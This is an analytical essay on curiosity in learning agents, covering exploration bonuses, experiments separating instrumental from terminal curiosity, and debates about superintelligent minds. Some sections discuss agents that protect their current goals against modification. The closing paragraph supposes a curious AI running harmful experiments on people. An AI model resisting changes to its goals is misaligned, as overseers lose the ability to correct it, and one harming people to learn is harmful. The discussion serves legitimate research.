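The reward function favored reaching the goal. On every layout Metoyer checked, the best policy would have reset the needs once or twice and still reached the goal, for a total of at least 1.46, while an agent that didn't reach the goal could earn at most 0.75. The learner didn't find the better policy. Most agents ended up acting almost at random, and where needs grew slowly, they used the reset less often than a random agent would. Corrections that preserve the best policy therefore don't guarantee that a limited learner will find it.

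The reset probably made the signal useless because, once the needs were at zero, picking up the key or opening the door earned almost nothing. That doesn't explain why agents did worse with the signal than without it. In one setting, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in 20 with the needs added, and in 1 with the needs and the reset. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, agents again succeeded in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 they succeeded in only 3.

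Even without the reset, the part of the signal that rewarded new views did worse by itself than a simple bonus for views the agent had seen less often in that episode. The full signal helped mainly because of its rewards for the key and the door, which Metoyer had chosen by hand.

### Choosing between planning and a bonus

A designer should try planning before adding a curiosity bonus if the agent can estimate the value of information and plan far enough ahead to see its benefit. Such an agent explores as much as the task calls for, and a bonus can only distort its choices. To test whether an agent needs the bonus, a designer can increase its planning depth and compare its performance with and without the bonus. If the bonus's advantage disappears as planning deepens, better planning can replace it.

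A fading bonus suits an agent that can't plan far enough ahead to see the value of exploring, in a world whose facts don't change. If the cube machine has 50 patches to survey and each survey takes as long as making one cube, a bonus that fades after the last patch reduces its output by 50 cubes. A bonus that keeps the machine resurveying a patch every day would reduce its output by a cube a day forever. The bonus should depend on visit counts or information gain, not on surprise. If the bonus must never change which policy is best, the designer can use a potential-based one.

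A lasting bonus is justified if the agent will still be limited after it has finished learning and the world keeps producing things worth finding. The forager meets both conditions because its worms keep moving and it can't remember where it has looked. If the ore under the patches shifted, and resurveying one patch a day raised the machine's average yield from 10 cubes to 12, a lasting bonus would be worth the cube a day the machine gives up. A lasting bonus makes novelty one of the agent's final goals, so the designer should first check whether the agent can easily trigger it without exploring, and should judge the result by the task reward alone.

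If the designer can simulate many lifetimes like the ones the agent will face, they can use a search to set the size and duration of the bonus. In the test with the invisible goal, the reward learned this way encouraged exploration only until the agent had found it.

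## Telling instrumental from terminal curiosity by behavior

A designer who gives an agent a lasting bonus for novelty knows that the agent values novelty as an end. Anyone else has to infer from its behavior whether it does. Instrumental and terminal curiosity can lead to the same exploration, so a tester learns most by changing something that affects only one of them.

| What the tester does | Agent with only instrumental curiosity | Agent with terminal curiosity |
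|---|---|---|
| Sells information that can't change any choice | Never buys | Buys if the price is low enough |
| Changes how long the agent can use the information | Explores more when more choices remain, and not at all on the last | Still explores on the last choice |
| Raises the payoffs that depend on the information, but not its price | Pays more | Pays no more for the part it values as an end |
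| Tells the agent which act is best | Stops investigating | Still wants the details |
| Offers useless noise | Ignores it | Takes it if it values surprise, ignores it if it values learning |
| Changes the goal | Investigates different things | Keeps investigating some of the same things |
| Watches after the decision is final | Stops | Continues |

An agent with both instrumental and terminal curiosity gives up more reward for useful information as the stakes rise, but it also gives up some reward for useless information.

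The stakes test works this way only if the amount the agent gives up for information stays fixed. In a bandit, the agent gives up reward to explore, so multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change how much an agent that wants only reward explores. An agent that also places a fixed value on knowledge explores less, because that value is now smaller relative to the reward it gives up.

In the fourth test, the tester should reveal only the best act, since a complete answer would satisfy both kinds of agent. *Dynamic Representation of the Subjective Value of Information* (Kobayashi, Lee and colleagues) states the principle behind this test, that the value of information depends on the evidence a person already has and the payoffs of the coming decision, so it should change when more evidence arrives.

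### Selling news that nobody can use

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, let people pay for early information about the results of lotteries they couldn't affect. In the first experiment, 40 people played lotteries with an equal chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. During an 18-second wait for each result, they watched five cards turn over one at a time, from whichever of two sets they chose. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. In the other, the colors were unrelated to the result. Choosing the informative set reduced any winnings by 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents.

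People chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of the available winnings to do so. They chose these cards well over half the time when the information was free, and less often as the price rose. A few purchases at the higher prices could be mistaken key presses, so Bennett and colleagues compared two models that both allow for random errors. In one, people value only money. The other adds a penalty for time spent in uncertainty. The second model fitted better for 37 of the 40 people, and it still fitted better overall when the trials with free information were excluded.

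In *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024) used a control group to account for errors. They didn't tell participants how much they gave up by choosing early news, so participants had to learn this from experience, as animals must. One group of 47 adults chose between "Find Out Now", which revealed at once whether they would win, and "Keep It Secret", which paid 50% more on average. A second group of 52 chose between two shapes with the same difference in pay and no early news. The odds of choosing the worse-paying option were about 1.8 times as high when it came with news, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 3.

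Some animals give up far more food for information. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which animals choose between an option that signals early whether food is coming and one that doesn't. Pigeons and starlings prefer the early signal even when that option is only a fifth as profitable. Monkeys, rats and mice also prefer early signals, but goldfish showed no such preference.

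An agent may seek useless news because good news is pleasant, rather than out of curiosity. Pigeons don't seem to seek signals that can only indicate a bad outcome, which suggests that they want good news. In the marble lottery described earlier, van Lieshout and colleagues tested this in people by varying uncertainty separately from gains and losses. People waited to see the result on 55.1% of trials when they stood to gain money and on 35.6% when they stood to lose it. They were also more willing to wait for news of larger gains, but less willing to wait for news of larger losses. These results fit a preference for good news, but that preference doesn't explain why curiosity rose with uncertainty for losses as well as gains.

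Terminal curiosity could come from a wish to know or a dislike of not knowing. Bennett and colleagues point out that choices alone can't distinguish these motives, because a model that rewards information predicts the same behavior as one that penalizes uncertainty. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, since an agent with either motive gives up money for information it can't use.

Watching people is also more reliable than asking them. In *Metacognition of curiosity* (Kim, Sakaki and Murayama, 2023), 243 people predicted how often they would pay to turn over a card a few seconds early. They turned over more cards than they had predicted.

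### Changing how long information stays useful

A lottery that nobody can affect shows only whether people want useless information. The Horizon Task, described in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021), compares useless and useful information within one game.

1. A player faces two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One pays more on average, but the player doesn't know which.
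2. The game dictates the first four pulls. In some games, the player pulls one machine once and the other three times, and so knows less about the first.
3. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times.
4. The researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games, because up to then the two are identical except for the number of choices left.

With one choice left, the player can't use anything learned from the less-known machine. With six left, a good result can help on the next five. Feng and colleagues summarize the choices with this formula:

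P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A × ΔI + B) / (√2 × σ)))

ΔR is the left machine's average so far minus the right machine's. ΔI is 1 if the left machine is less known, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if the player has pulled each twice. B is any preference for the left side, and σ measures how random the choices are. A is the information bonus, the number of points by which the less-known machine's average can be lower with the player still choosing it half the time. An agent with only instrumental curiosity would have a positive A in long games but not in short ones, while a terminally curious agent would have a positive A in both.

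Feng and colleagues' 46 participants had higher A and σ in long games. They favored the less-known machine more when they could use what they learned, and they also chose more randomly, which is a cruder way of exploring.

The effect on A isn't always clear. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave the task to 82 students, who chose the less-known machine 51.5% of the time with one choice left and 54.9% with six, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 51.5% suggests that these students placed almost no value on information for its own sake, at least about slot machines.

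Sadeghiyeh and colleagues also measured how steeply each student discounted future money. If exploration is planned, more patient people should explore more in long games. Steep discounters did show a smaller increase in exploration from short to long games, but mainly because they chose the less-known machine more often in short games, where the information was useless. Some of them may simply have liked taking risks, so a positive value of A in short games is only weak evidence of terminal curiosity.

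### Exploring that made no difference

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 236 people the Horizon Task and two other bandit tasks, then retested 175 of them six weeks later. They also calculated which strategies would have earned the most. In the Horizon Task, favoring the less-known machine made no difference to earnings. Pulling that machine first in a long game never changed which machine looked better with the payoffs they used, but with payoffs from an earlier study, it did so in 12.5% of the relevant games and improved the player's judgment in 9.3%.

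Exploration in these games may therefore look terminal to someone who knows the payoffs, but the players didn't know them. A player who thought that a machine pulled only once might easily be better had an instrumental reason to try it again, even though doing so never helped. An observer should judge an agent's exploration by what it could expect to learn rather than what it learned.

The results also weaken the claim that people explore more in long games than in short ones because they are seeking information. Witte and colleagues' participants avoided the less-known machine in short games and avoided it less in long ones, but on the whole they didn't seek it out. In another task, where payoffs drifted over time, people avoided uncertain options even though favoring them would have earned considerably more. People can therefore fail to explore because they dislike uncertainty, even when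 the information would be useful.

The Horizon Task is also a poor way to classify one person. Players' scores for seeking out the less-known machine had an agreement of only 0.30 between the two sessions, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because Witte and colleagues changed the task, for example by halving the number of games and hiding earlier rewards. Even so, to learn what one agent values, a tester should test it many times under each condition.

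### Watching after the decision is final

In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, 38 people decided how far to inflate a balloon, and either banked their money or burst the balloon. After each outcome, they could wait to see how far the balloon could have gone. They chose to do so on 52% of trials after banking and 40% after a burst. After banking, they looked more often when each pump was worth more and when the wait was shorter.

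These people had more balloons to come, so if they thought the limits followed a pattern, learning one balloon's limit could help them with the next. They may also have wanted to know how much money they had missed. To rule out the first explanation, a tester would have to offer the information after the last balloon, when it could no longer help with any decision.

### Why useless information may not be useless

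The tests depend on the information really being useless to the agent. **Unforeseen uses** are the most direct problem. Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, use a model in which news of an event that people can't change still helps them to plan for it. Someone waiting to hear about a job can start thinking about its projects sooner. Suppose the event has probability p, planning for it brings a benefit U if it happens, and planning takes effort C. The person has three options:

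- Buy the news and plan only if the event will happen: p × (U − C) − price
- Plan without the news: p × U − C
- Don't plan, and enjoy the free time: L

The news is worth buying when doing so leaves the person better off than either planning without it or not planning. With U = 1.5, C = 0.8, L = 0.25 and a price of 0.1, buying the news leaves the person 0.14 better off if the event has a probability of 70%. At 30% it's better not to plan, and at 90% it's slightly better to plan without the news.

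Bari and Gershman asked 227 people to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, after which they might win or lose $1,000. Participants said whether they would pay to learn the result at the start. They wanted to know more when the win or loss was more probable. If they had wanted to reduce uncertainty, their interest would have been strongest at 50%, so planning explains this pattern better, though the pleasure of expecting a likely win may have contributed. The choices were hypothetical, and planning is a less plausible explanation when the wait is 18 seconds and the stake is 20 cents.

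A tester can also be wrong about what the subject believes, as with the people in the marble lottery who thought they could influence the draw.

Habits are harder to rule out. An animal or person may seek information in the laboratory because doing so has usually been useful elsewhere. In *Why do we seek information about the future?*, Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026) argue that people and animals value useless news because of how they estimate its value, and show that the resulting preferences are well suited to solving problems organisms face in nature. On this account, the preference for information exists because information is useful, even though it also leads people and animals to seek useless information.

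One test for a habit is to give the agent time to learn that the information doesn't increase its reward. A learned habit should then fade, but Bennett and colleagues found no significant change over seven blocks of 16 trials. This is evidence against a habit that people unlearn within an hour, but only weak evidence about one that evolution fixed or a lifetime of experience reinforced.

**Unknown priors** make it hard to tell instrumental from terminal curiosity even when the information is useful, because almost any single act of exploring is instrumentally justified under some prior. The 80% test of site B was worth 10 cubes to a cube machine that gave B a 0.4 probability of being rich. If the machine gives up 12 cubes for the test, the tester might conclude that it values knowledge for its own sake at 2 cubes. But the test is worth exactly 12 cubes to a machine that gives B a 0.44 probability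 of being rich and values knowledge only instrumentally.

Several acts together are more informative, because one prior has to explain them all. If every payoff doubles, the value of information also doubles, whatever the prior. The price that an agent will pay is therefore:

highest price = v × stakes + t

Here v is what the information is worth to the agent's goal at the original stakes, and t is what knowing is worth to the agent in itself. Measurements at two different stakes determine both. At double stakes, the machine with the 0.44 prior would give up 24 cubes for the information, and the machine that values knowledge in itself would give up 22.

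### When an agent ignores the answer

The opposite case is an agent that doesn't look when it should. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where AI agents would come across them. In the benchmarks Terminal-Bench (tasks in a computer terminal) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), they put the solution in a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld (everyday tasks such as managing email), they added a command described as returning the complete solution to the task. The table gives results for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which made ten attempts at each task.

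| Benchmark | Saw that a solution existed | Opened or ran it | Solved without planted solution | Solved with planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Other models behaved similarly, and none used the AppWorld solution in more than about 6% of attempts. Renaming the file, even to tell the agent to read it first, didn't help.

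Reading the file would have been worthwhile on almost any reasonable prior. If the Terminal-Bench agent gave the file only a 5% chance of holding a usable solution, reading it would have taken one command and raised the agent's chance of success by about 0.05 × 55.5, or 2.8 percentage points. An agent that wanted to complete the task, noticed the file and judged its value correctly would usually have opened it, but so would an agent that simply liked to know what unfamiliar files contain.

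The failure therefore doesn't reveal which kind of curiosity the agents lacked, or that they were indifferent to the task. Engländer and colleagues call what was missing "environmental curiosity", by which they mean the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. That is mostly a skill that instrumental curiosity needs. Several of their results suggest that the agents often failed to see that the file mattered:

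- When the model used more reasoning, it opened the Terminal-Bench solution in 37% of attempts instead of 11%.
- When a message prompted it to reflect just after it saw the file, the rate rose from 37% to 53%.
- When its instructions told it to find and run the file, it did so 95% of the time and solved 82% of the tasks.

Alternatively, the agents may have distrusted the file or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a second model read the agents' reasoning from attempts where they saw the solution but didn't use it. It found no case of an agent suspecting a trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of cases. In most cases, the reasoning never mentioned the solution or mentioned it only in passing. This is good evidence against deliberate rejection, but it isn't conclusive, because training could make a model pass over answer files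 without writing down a reason. The instruction to run the file also gave the agent permission, so the 95% doesn't show whether the instruction worked by making the agent notice the file or by making it feel free to look.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a dedicated file editor generally helped agents solve more tasks but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. An agent can therefore get better at its goal while investigating less. All the models were open-weight, and the effect of extra reasoning suggests that stronger models could have quite different rates.

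### A combined test

Suppose a tester can copy a cube machine and reset the copies between trials, so that every trial starts from the same beliefs. The machine again chooses between a certain 50 cubes at site A and either 100 or none at site B. The tester offers the 80% test of site B and finds that the most cubes the machine will give up for it is 12.

Four explanations fit the machine's behavior. It may have a prior of 0.44 and not value knowledge for its own sake. It may have a prior of 0.4 and expect the reading to be worth 2 more cubes at later sites. It may have the same prior and a learned habit of giving up 2 cubes too many. Or it may value knowing what is under a site as much as 2 cubes. The table shows the most cubes the machine would give up for a reading under each explanation.

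| Offer | Higher prior | Later use | Learned habit | Terminal curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before choosing a site | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Same, with the yields of A and B doubled | 24 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Site B is closed for good | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B is closed, and the machine will be scrapped after this season | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Same, after hundreds of useless tests at other closed sites | 0 | 0 | Falls towards 0 | 2 |

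If the machine gives up 24 cubes for the information at double stakes and 0 when B is closed, a higher prior explains both results and the tester can stop. If it gives up 22 at double stakes and 2 when B is closed, something other than the decision between A and B is worth 2 cubes to it. If those 2 cubes drop to 0 when the machine has no future, it was gathering the information for later use, and if they shrink as it gains experience, they came from habit.

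The machine also has to believe what the tester tells it. A machine that wants only cubes but thinks there is a 20% chance that B will reopen this season would give up 0.2 × 10 = 2 cubes for a test of the closed site, the same as the terminally curious machine. Doubling the yields would again distinguish them, because the doubtful machine would then give up 4 cubes, while the terminally curious one would still give up 2.

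If the machine still gives up 2 cubes after all this, the tester can next offer a reading from a broken scanner that shows random results. The machine probably values surprise if it gives up cubes for that too, and learning about the site if it refuses.

A machine that buys useless tests out of a habit that experience can't change would pay the same prices as a terminally curious one. The tester can distinguish them by offering to remove the machine's tendency to buy such tests. Suppose each test sells for 1 cube. A machine that wants only cubes should accept, since it would save a cube per test, but one that values each answer at 2 cubes should refuse, since it would lose more than it saved. This works only if the machine understands its own motives well enough to judge the offer, so a refusal is better evidence of terminal curiosity in an agent that has handled similar choices well.

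## Judging the claim that intelligence needs curiosity as a final goal

A tester can look for terminal curiosity in one machine at a time. Some people argue that the answer is already known for any highly intelligent machine, because a mind can't do without it:

1. Many of the most useful discoveries had no foreseeable use when people made them.
2. An agent that investigates only what it expects to be useful will miss such discoveries.
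3. An agent that makes them must therefore want knowledge as an end in itself.

The first premise has plenty of support. Physicists studied electricity and magnetism long before anyone could have planned a radio. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject the conclusion, grant that a mind with no interest in new things might die because it never learned some fact.

### Learning progress as a drive

Schmidhuber has developed the main formal version of the idea since 1990. In his theory, an agent keeps a record of everything it has done and observed, and a model that compresses the record, so that it takes fewer bits to store. The agent gets an intrinsic reward whenever it improves the model:

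intrinsic reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

Suppose the cube machine has recorded the color of 1,000 patches and whether each was rich. Half were rich, so without a rule, recording which ones takes 1,000 bits. The machine then discovers that dark patches are rich and pale ones barren, with 50 exceptions. If stating this rule takes 40 bits and listing the exceptions takes about 280, the record shrinks by about 680 bits, which is the machine's reward. Further patches that fit the rule earn nothing, because the machine has already learned the rule.

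This measure avoids the noise trap. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, imagines a world of red boxes, each holding a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes that produce white noise. An agent rewarded for prediction errors, like the first one he designed, in 1990, would be drawn to the blue boxes, while an agent rewarded for progress learns to open the next red one. In several of his experiments, such rewards also helped agents collect external reward faster.

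The drive is most useful when external rewards are rare. Suppose a prize lies beyond the last of 20 rooms, and each room has two doors, one leading onward and one back to the start. A learner that only repeats what has earned reward will choose doors at random until it first finds the prize, with about a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt. An agent that is also rewarded for learning about each new room has a reason to return to the farthest room it has reached and try the other door. If it remembers where each door led, it will find the prize after about ten wrong choices.

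A planner that suspects there is a prize somewhere would also need about ten, with no reward for learning. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* grants that idealized universal agents would discover and use curiosity by themselves, to the extent that it helps. It argues for building the drive in because a real agent can do only so many operations per second and shouldn't have to spend them working out that learning is useful. This argument is about limited agents, and it justifies the drive by its usefulness for other goals.

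The argument also assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can always design an environment where the curiosity drive makes an agent do worse. But he may concede too much about idealized agents, since AIXI with a dogmatic prior never discovers that exploring would help.

### Investigating without delight

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the argument for terminal curiosity rests on a false choice between delight in discovery and no investigation at all. Human curiosity includes an impulse to investigate, pleasure in finding out and approval of that pleasure, but the knowledge comes from investigating. A mind could investigate for other reasons, just as the chess program Stockfish beats the best humans without looking forward to the thrill of winning.

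The planner in the 20 rooms refutes the claim in its logical form, because it explores thoroughly even though its only final goal is the prize.

The second premise of the argument fails to distinguish between predicting a particular discovery and predicting that research will be useful. Nobody could have predicted the radio from the first experiments with magnets, but someone could have predicted that studying strange forces would sometimes be useful. That more general prediction is enough to give an agent an instrumental reason for the experiments. As in Yudkowsky's argument about paperclips and electromagnetism, any evidence that open-ended study is useful would also persuade an agent that wants only cubes to do it.

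But the agent may not have that evidence. At the start of its life, it can't look back on centuries of discoveries as a historian can.

### Learning which oddities pay

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could learn from experience what is worth a closer look. Evolution shaped people's sense of this over a huge number of cases. A mind without that instinct could study past cases, form the general concept of information that turns out to be valuable for non-obvious reasons, and pursue such information as a policy. It might even choose what to investigate better than people do. Human curiosity is older than science, so students who enjoy stories about Thor's lightning bolts may be bored by the far more useful mathematics of how lightning works.

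The most valuable surprises may be too rare to learn from. Suppose one odd patch in 10,000 hides ore worth 100,000 cubes, and a survey takes 4 cubes' worth of digging time. Each survey is then worth 10 cubes on average, so the machine should survey every odd patch. But the machine assigns a probability of 0.5 to ore being this common and 0.5 to odd patches never hiding anything.

If the machine looks only one survey ahead, it will continue as long as the first possibility has a probability above 0.4. Each empty patch lowers that probability slightly, and after about 4,055 in a row the machine will stop for good. Even when the rare ore exists, there is a two-thirds chance that the machine will stop without finding any. A machine that planned further ahead would continue longer, because one find would show that all later surveys were worthwhile. But with a fixed discount factor, it too would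 eventually stop.

A second machine that valued each answer at 5 cubes for its own sake would never stop surveying. It would gain an average of 6 cubes per survey if the rare ore exists, but lose 4 per survey if it doesn't. This drive therefore helps only if the ore exists, and a designer who knew that it did could get the same benefit by giving the first machine a better prior. Natural selection acted on many millions of lives, far more than any one animal can observe. An inherited drive is one way for an animal to benefit from them, but an inherited prior could do the same.

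So the objection shows that an agent needs good starting assumptions, but these needn't take the form of a final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to generalize from far fewer examples than evolution needed. That is plausible, because a machine that learned geology could judge kinds of patches it had never dug, but it is much less certain for weaker systems. The language-model agents that ignored planted solutions to their own tasks failed to investigate something obviously relevant and easy to check.

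### Rules and goals in limited agents

Estimating the value of every odd fact also takes time. Suppose the machine finds 100 odd patches. Surveying 60 of them would gain 3 cubes each, and surveying the other 40 would lose 1 cube each. If working out which kind a patch is takes 1 cube's worth of computation, a machine that always does so first gains 180 − 100 = 80 cubes. One that surveys every odd patch without checking gains 180 − 40 = 140.

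This supports Schmidhuber's case for building something in, but a rule would be enough. The machine can follow the rule "survey odd patches" because doing so gains cubes, without valuing surveys in themselves. If conditions change and only 10 of the next 100 patches are worth surveying, the rule loses 60 cubes. A machine that follows the rule as a means has a reason to drop it once it notices the loss, while a machine that values each answer at 2 cubes will go on surveying.

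Some learners can't easily be given such a rule except through their rewards. For a learner like the forager that couldn't remember where it had looked, a curiosity reward can be the best available design, but that doesn't mean more capable agents need one.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives a different reason to make knowledge a final goal. It considers a "delusion box" that lets an agent control its own observations. The box undermines agents that seek reward, a goal or correct predictions, since each can get what it seeks by faking its inputs. An agent that seeks knowledge behaves as intended, because made-up observations teach it nothing about the world. This is an advantage of terminal curiosity, but it makes an agent harder to fool without making it more intelligent. A designer who wanted cubes would still have to get the knowledge-seeker to make them.

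### Whether a mind would adopt the drive

Yudkowsky and Soares end their reply by arguing that a mind that already accounts for the value of information has no reason to start valuing discovery for its own sake. They imagine a pill that makes a person care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, the person would beg not to be changed back, but that is no reason to take the pill now. A curiosity pill would look much the same to a machine that wants cubes. They also compare the curiosity pill to a drug that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door, which wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries.

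This step assumes that agents protect their present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. An agent is instrumentally rational if it takes suitable means to the goals it has. While the cube machine wants only cubes, it digs for cubes. After the pill it wants cubes and answers, and it pursues both. It never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time, so by this standard taking the pill isn't irrational.

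The usual answer is that the machine chooses the pill while it still wants only cubes, and it can foresee the result. Suppose it has 100 days left and makes 10 cubes a day. After the pill it would do one useless survey a day, make 9 cubes, and value each answer as much as 2 cubes. Whether it takes the pill depends on how it values the future:

| How the machine values its future | Without the pill | With the pill |
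|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will act on the new one | 1,000 | 900 |
| By its present goal, wrongly expecting to act as before | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| By whatever goal it has on each day | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The first machine refuses the pill, the second is indifferent and might take it by accident, and the third takes it gladly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that being able to change itself does not harm an agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goal.

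Southan and colleagues are therefore right that having a goal doesn't by itself commit an agent to protecting it. The commitment comes from wanting more cubes over the whole future, whatever the agent may want by then. Yudkowsky and Soares's cube machine has a goal of this kind, so their argument works for it, but not for every possible agent. Gallow finds only a bias towards keeping one's desires in many simple decisions, which gives some support for a more general tendency to protect goals.

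Even if the timing problem refuted the argument for goal preservation, it would give little support to the claim that intelligence needs curiosity as a final goal. It would show that a rational agent may take the pill, but not that the agent has any reason to.

The assumption is also less secure for real agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the result of Everitt and colleagues fails when the agent's rationality is limited. A machine that misjudges the effects of modifying itself could gain or lose a curiosity drive for no good reason.

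### Whether a mind would give the drive up

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is in tension with the argument about the pill, because if agents protect their present goals, one that values knowledge as an end will protect that goal too.

A machine that values each answer as much as 2 cubes might do 30 useless surveys, each of which loses it 1 cube. Dropping its drive for answers would gain it 30 cubes but lose it answers that it values at 60, so by its own standards it should refuse. It might well accept a better method of choosing surveys, but it would use that method to get more answers as well as more cubes.

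The prediction that curiosity will be replaced makes sense for a drive that is only a mechanism, such as an impulse the agent doesn't endorse or a habit that stands in for a calculation it couldn't do before. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, since they expect the pressure towards efficiency to act on AIs that don't otherwise prefer to pursue information in an emotional way. A terminally curious agent at least wants the information for its own sake. It is therefore likely to replace inefficient habits of investigation, but unlikely to replace a stable final goal of knowing things.

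### What training might produce

Trained systems may have curiosity as a final goal even though instrumental curiosity can be enough. Training adjusts a system according to what it does, and the two kinds of curiosity often lead to the same actions. If the cube machine meets 100 odd patches in training and only one is useless to survey, a drive to survey them all barely hurts its performance, so training has little to correct.

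The theory of the value of information can't settle the matter either. Bostrom points out that the standard model assumes that knowledge has no final value, so it describes agents without terminal curiosity and is no evidence that real agents lack it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could acquire curiosity as a final goal in training. They suggest that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They are fairly confident that these wouldn't match human curiosity, which they regard as one quaint and inefficient way of seeking information. That seems right, since a system can be driven to find out quite different things from those that interest people.

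### Whether a curious AI would value people

Yudkowsky and Soares were responding to the hope that a superintelligence would inevitably share human emotions and desires, including curiosity, and would therefore treat people well. Curiosity would not ensure good treatment, because an AI could be interested in people without caring what happens to them, just as a collector can find beetles fascinating and still pin them to a board.

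Schmidhuber's drive illustrates another problem, that interest fades. Suppose an AI with this drive saves 100 bits a day by studying people, that the savings halve every year as it learns their patterns, and that studying some other subject always saves 10 bits a day. After four years, studying people would save only about 6 bits a day, so the AI would have turned to the other subject. Even while the AI studied people, the drive would reward it for what it learned, and the AI would have no reason to prefer harmless experiments to harmful ones that taught it more.
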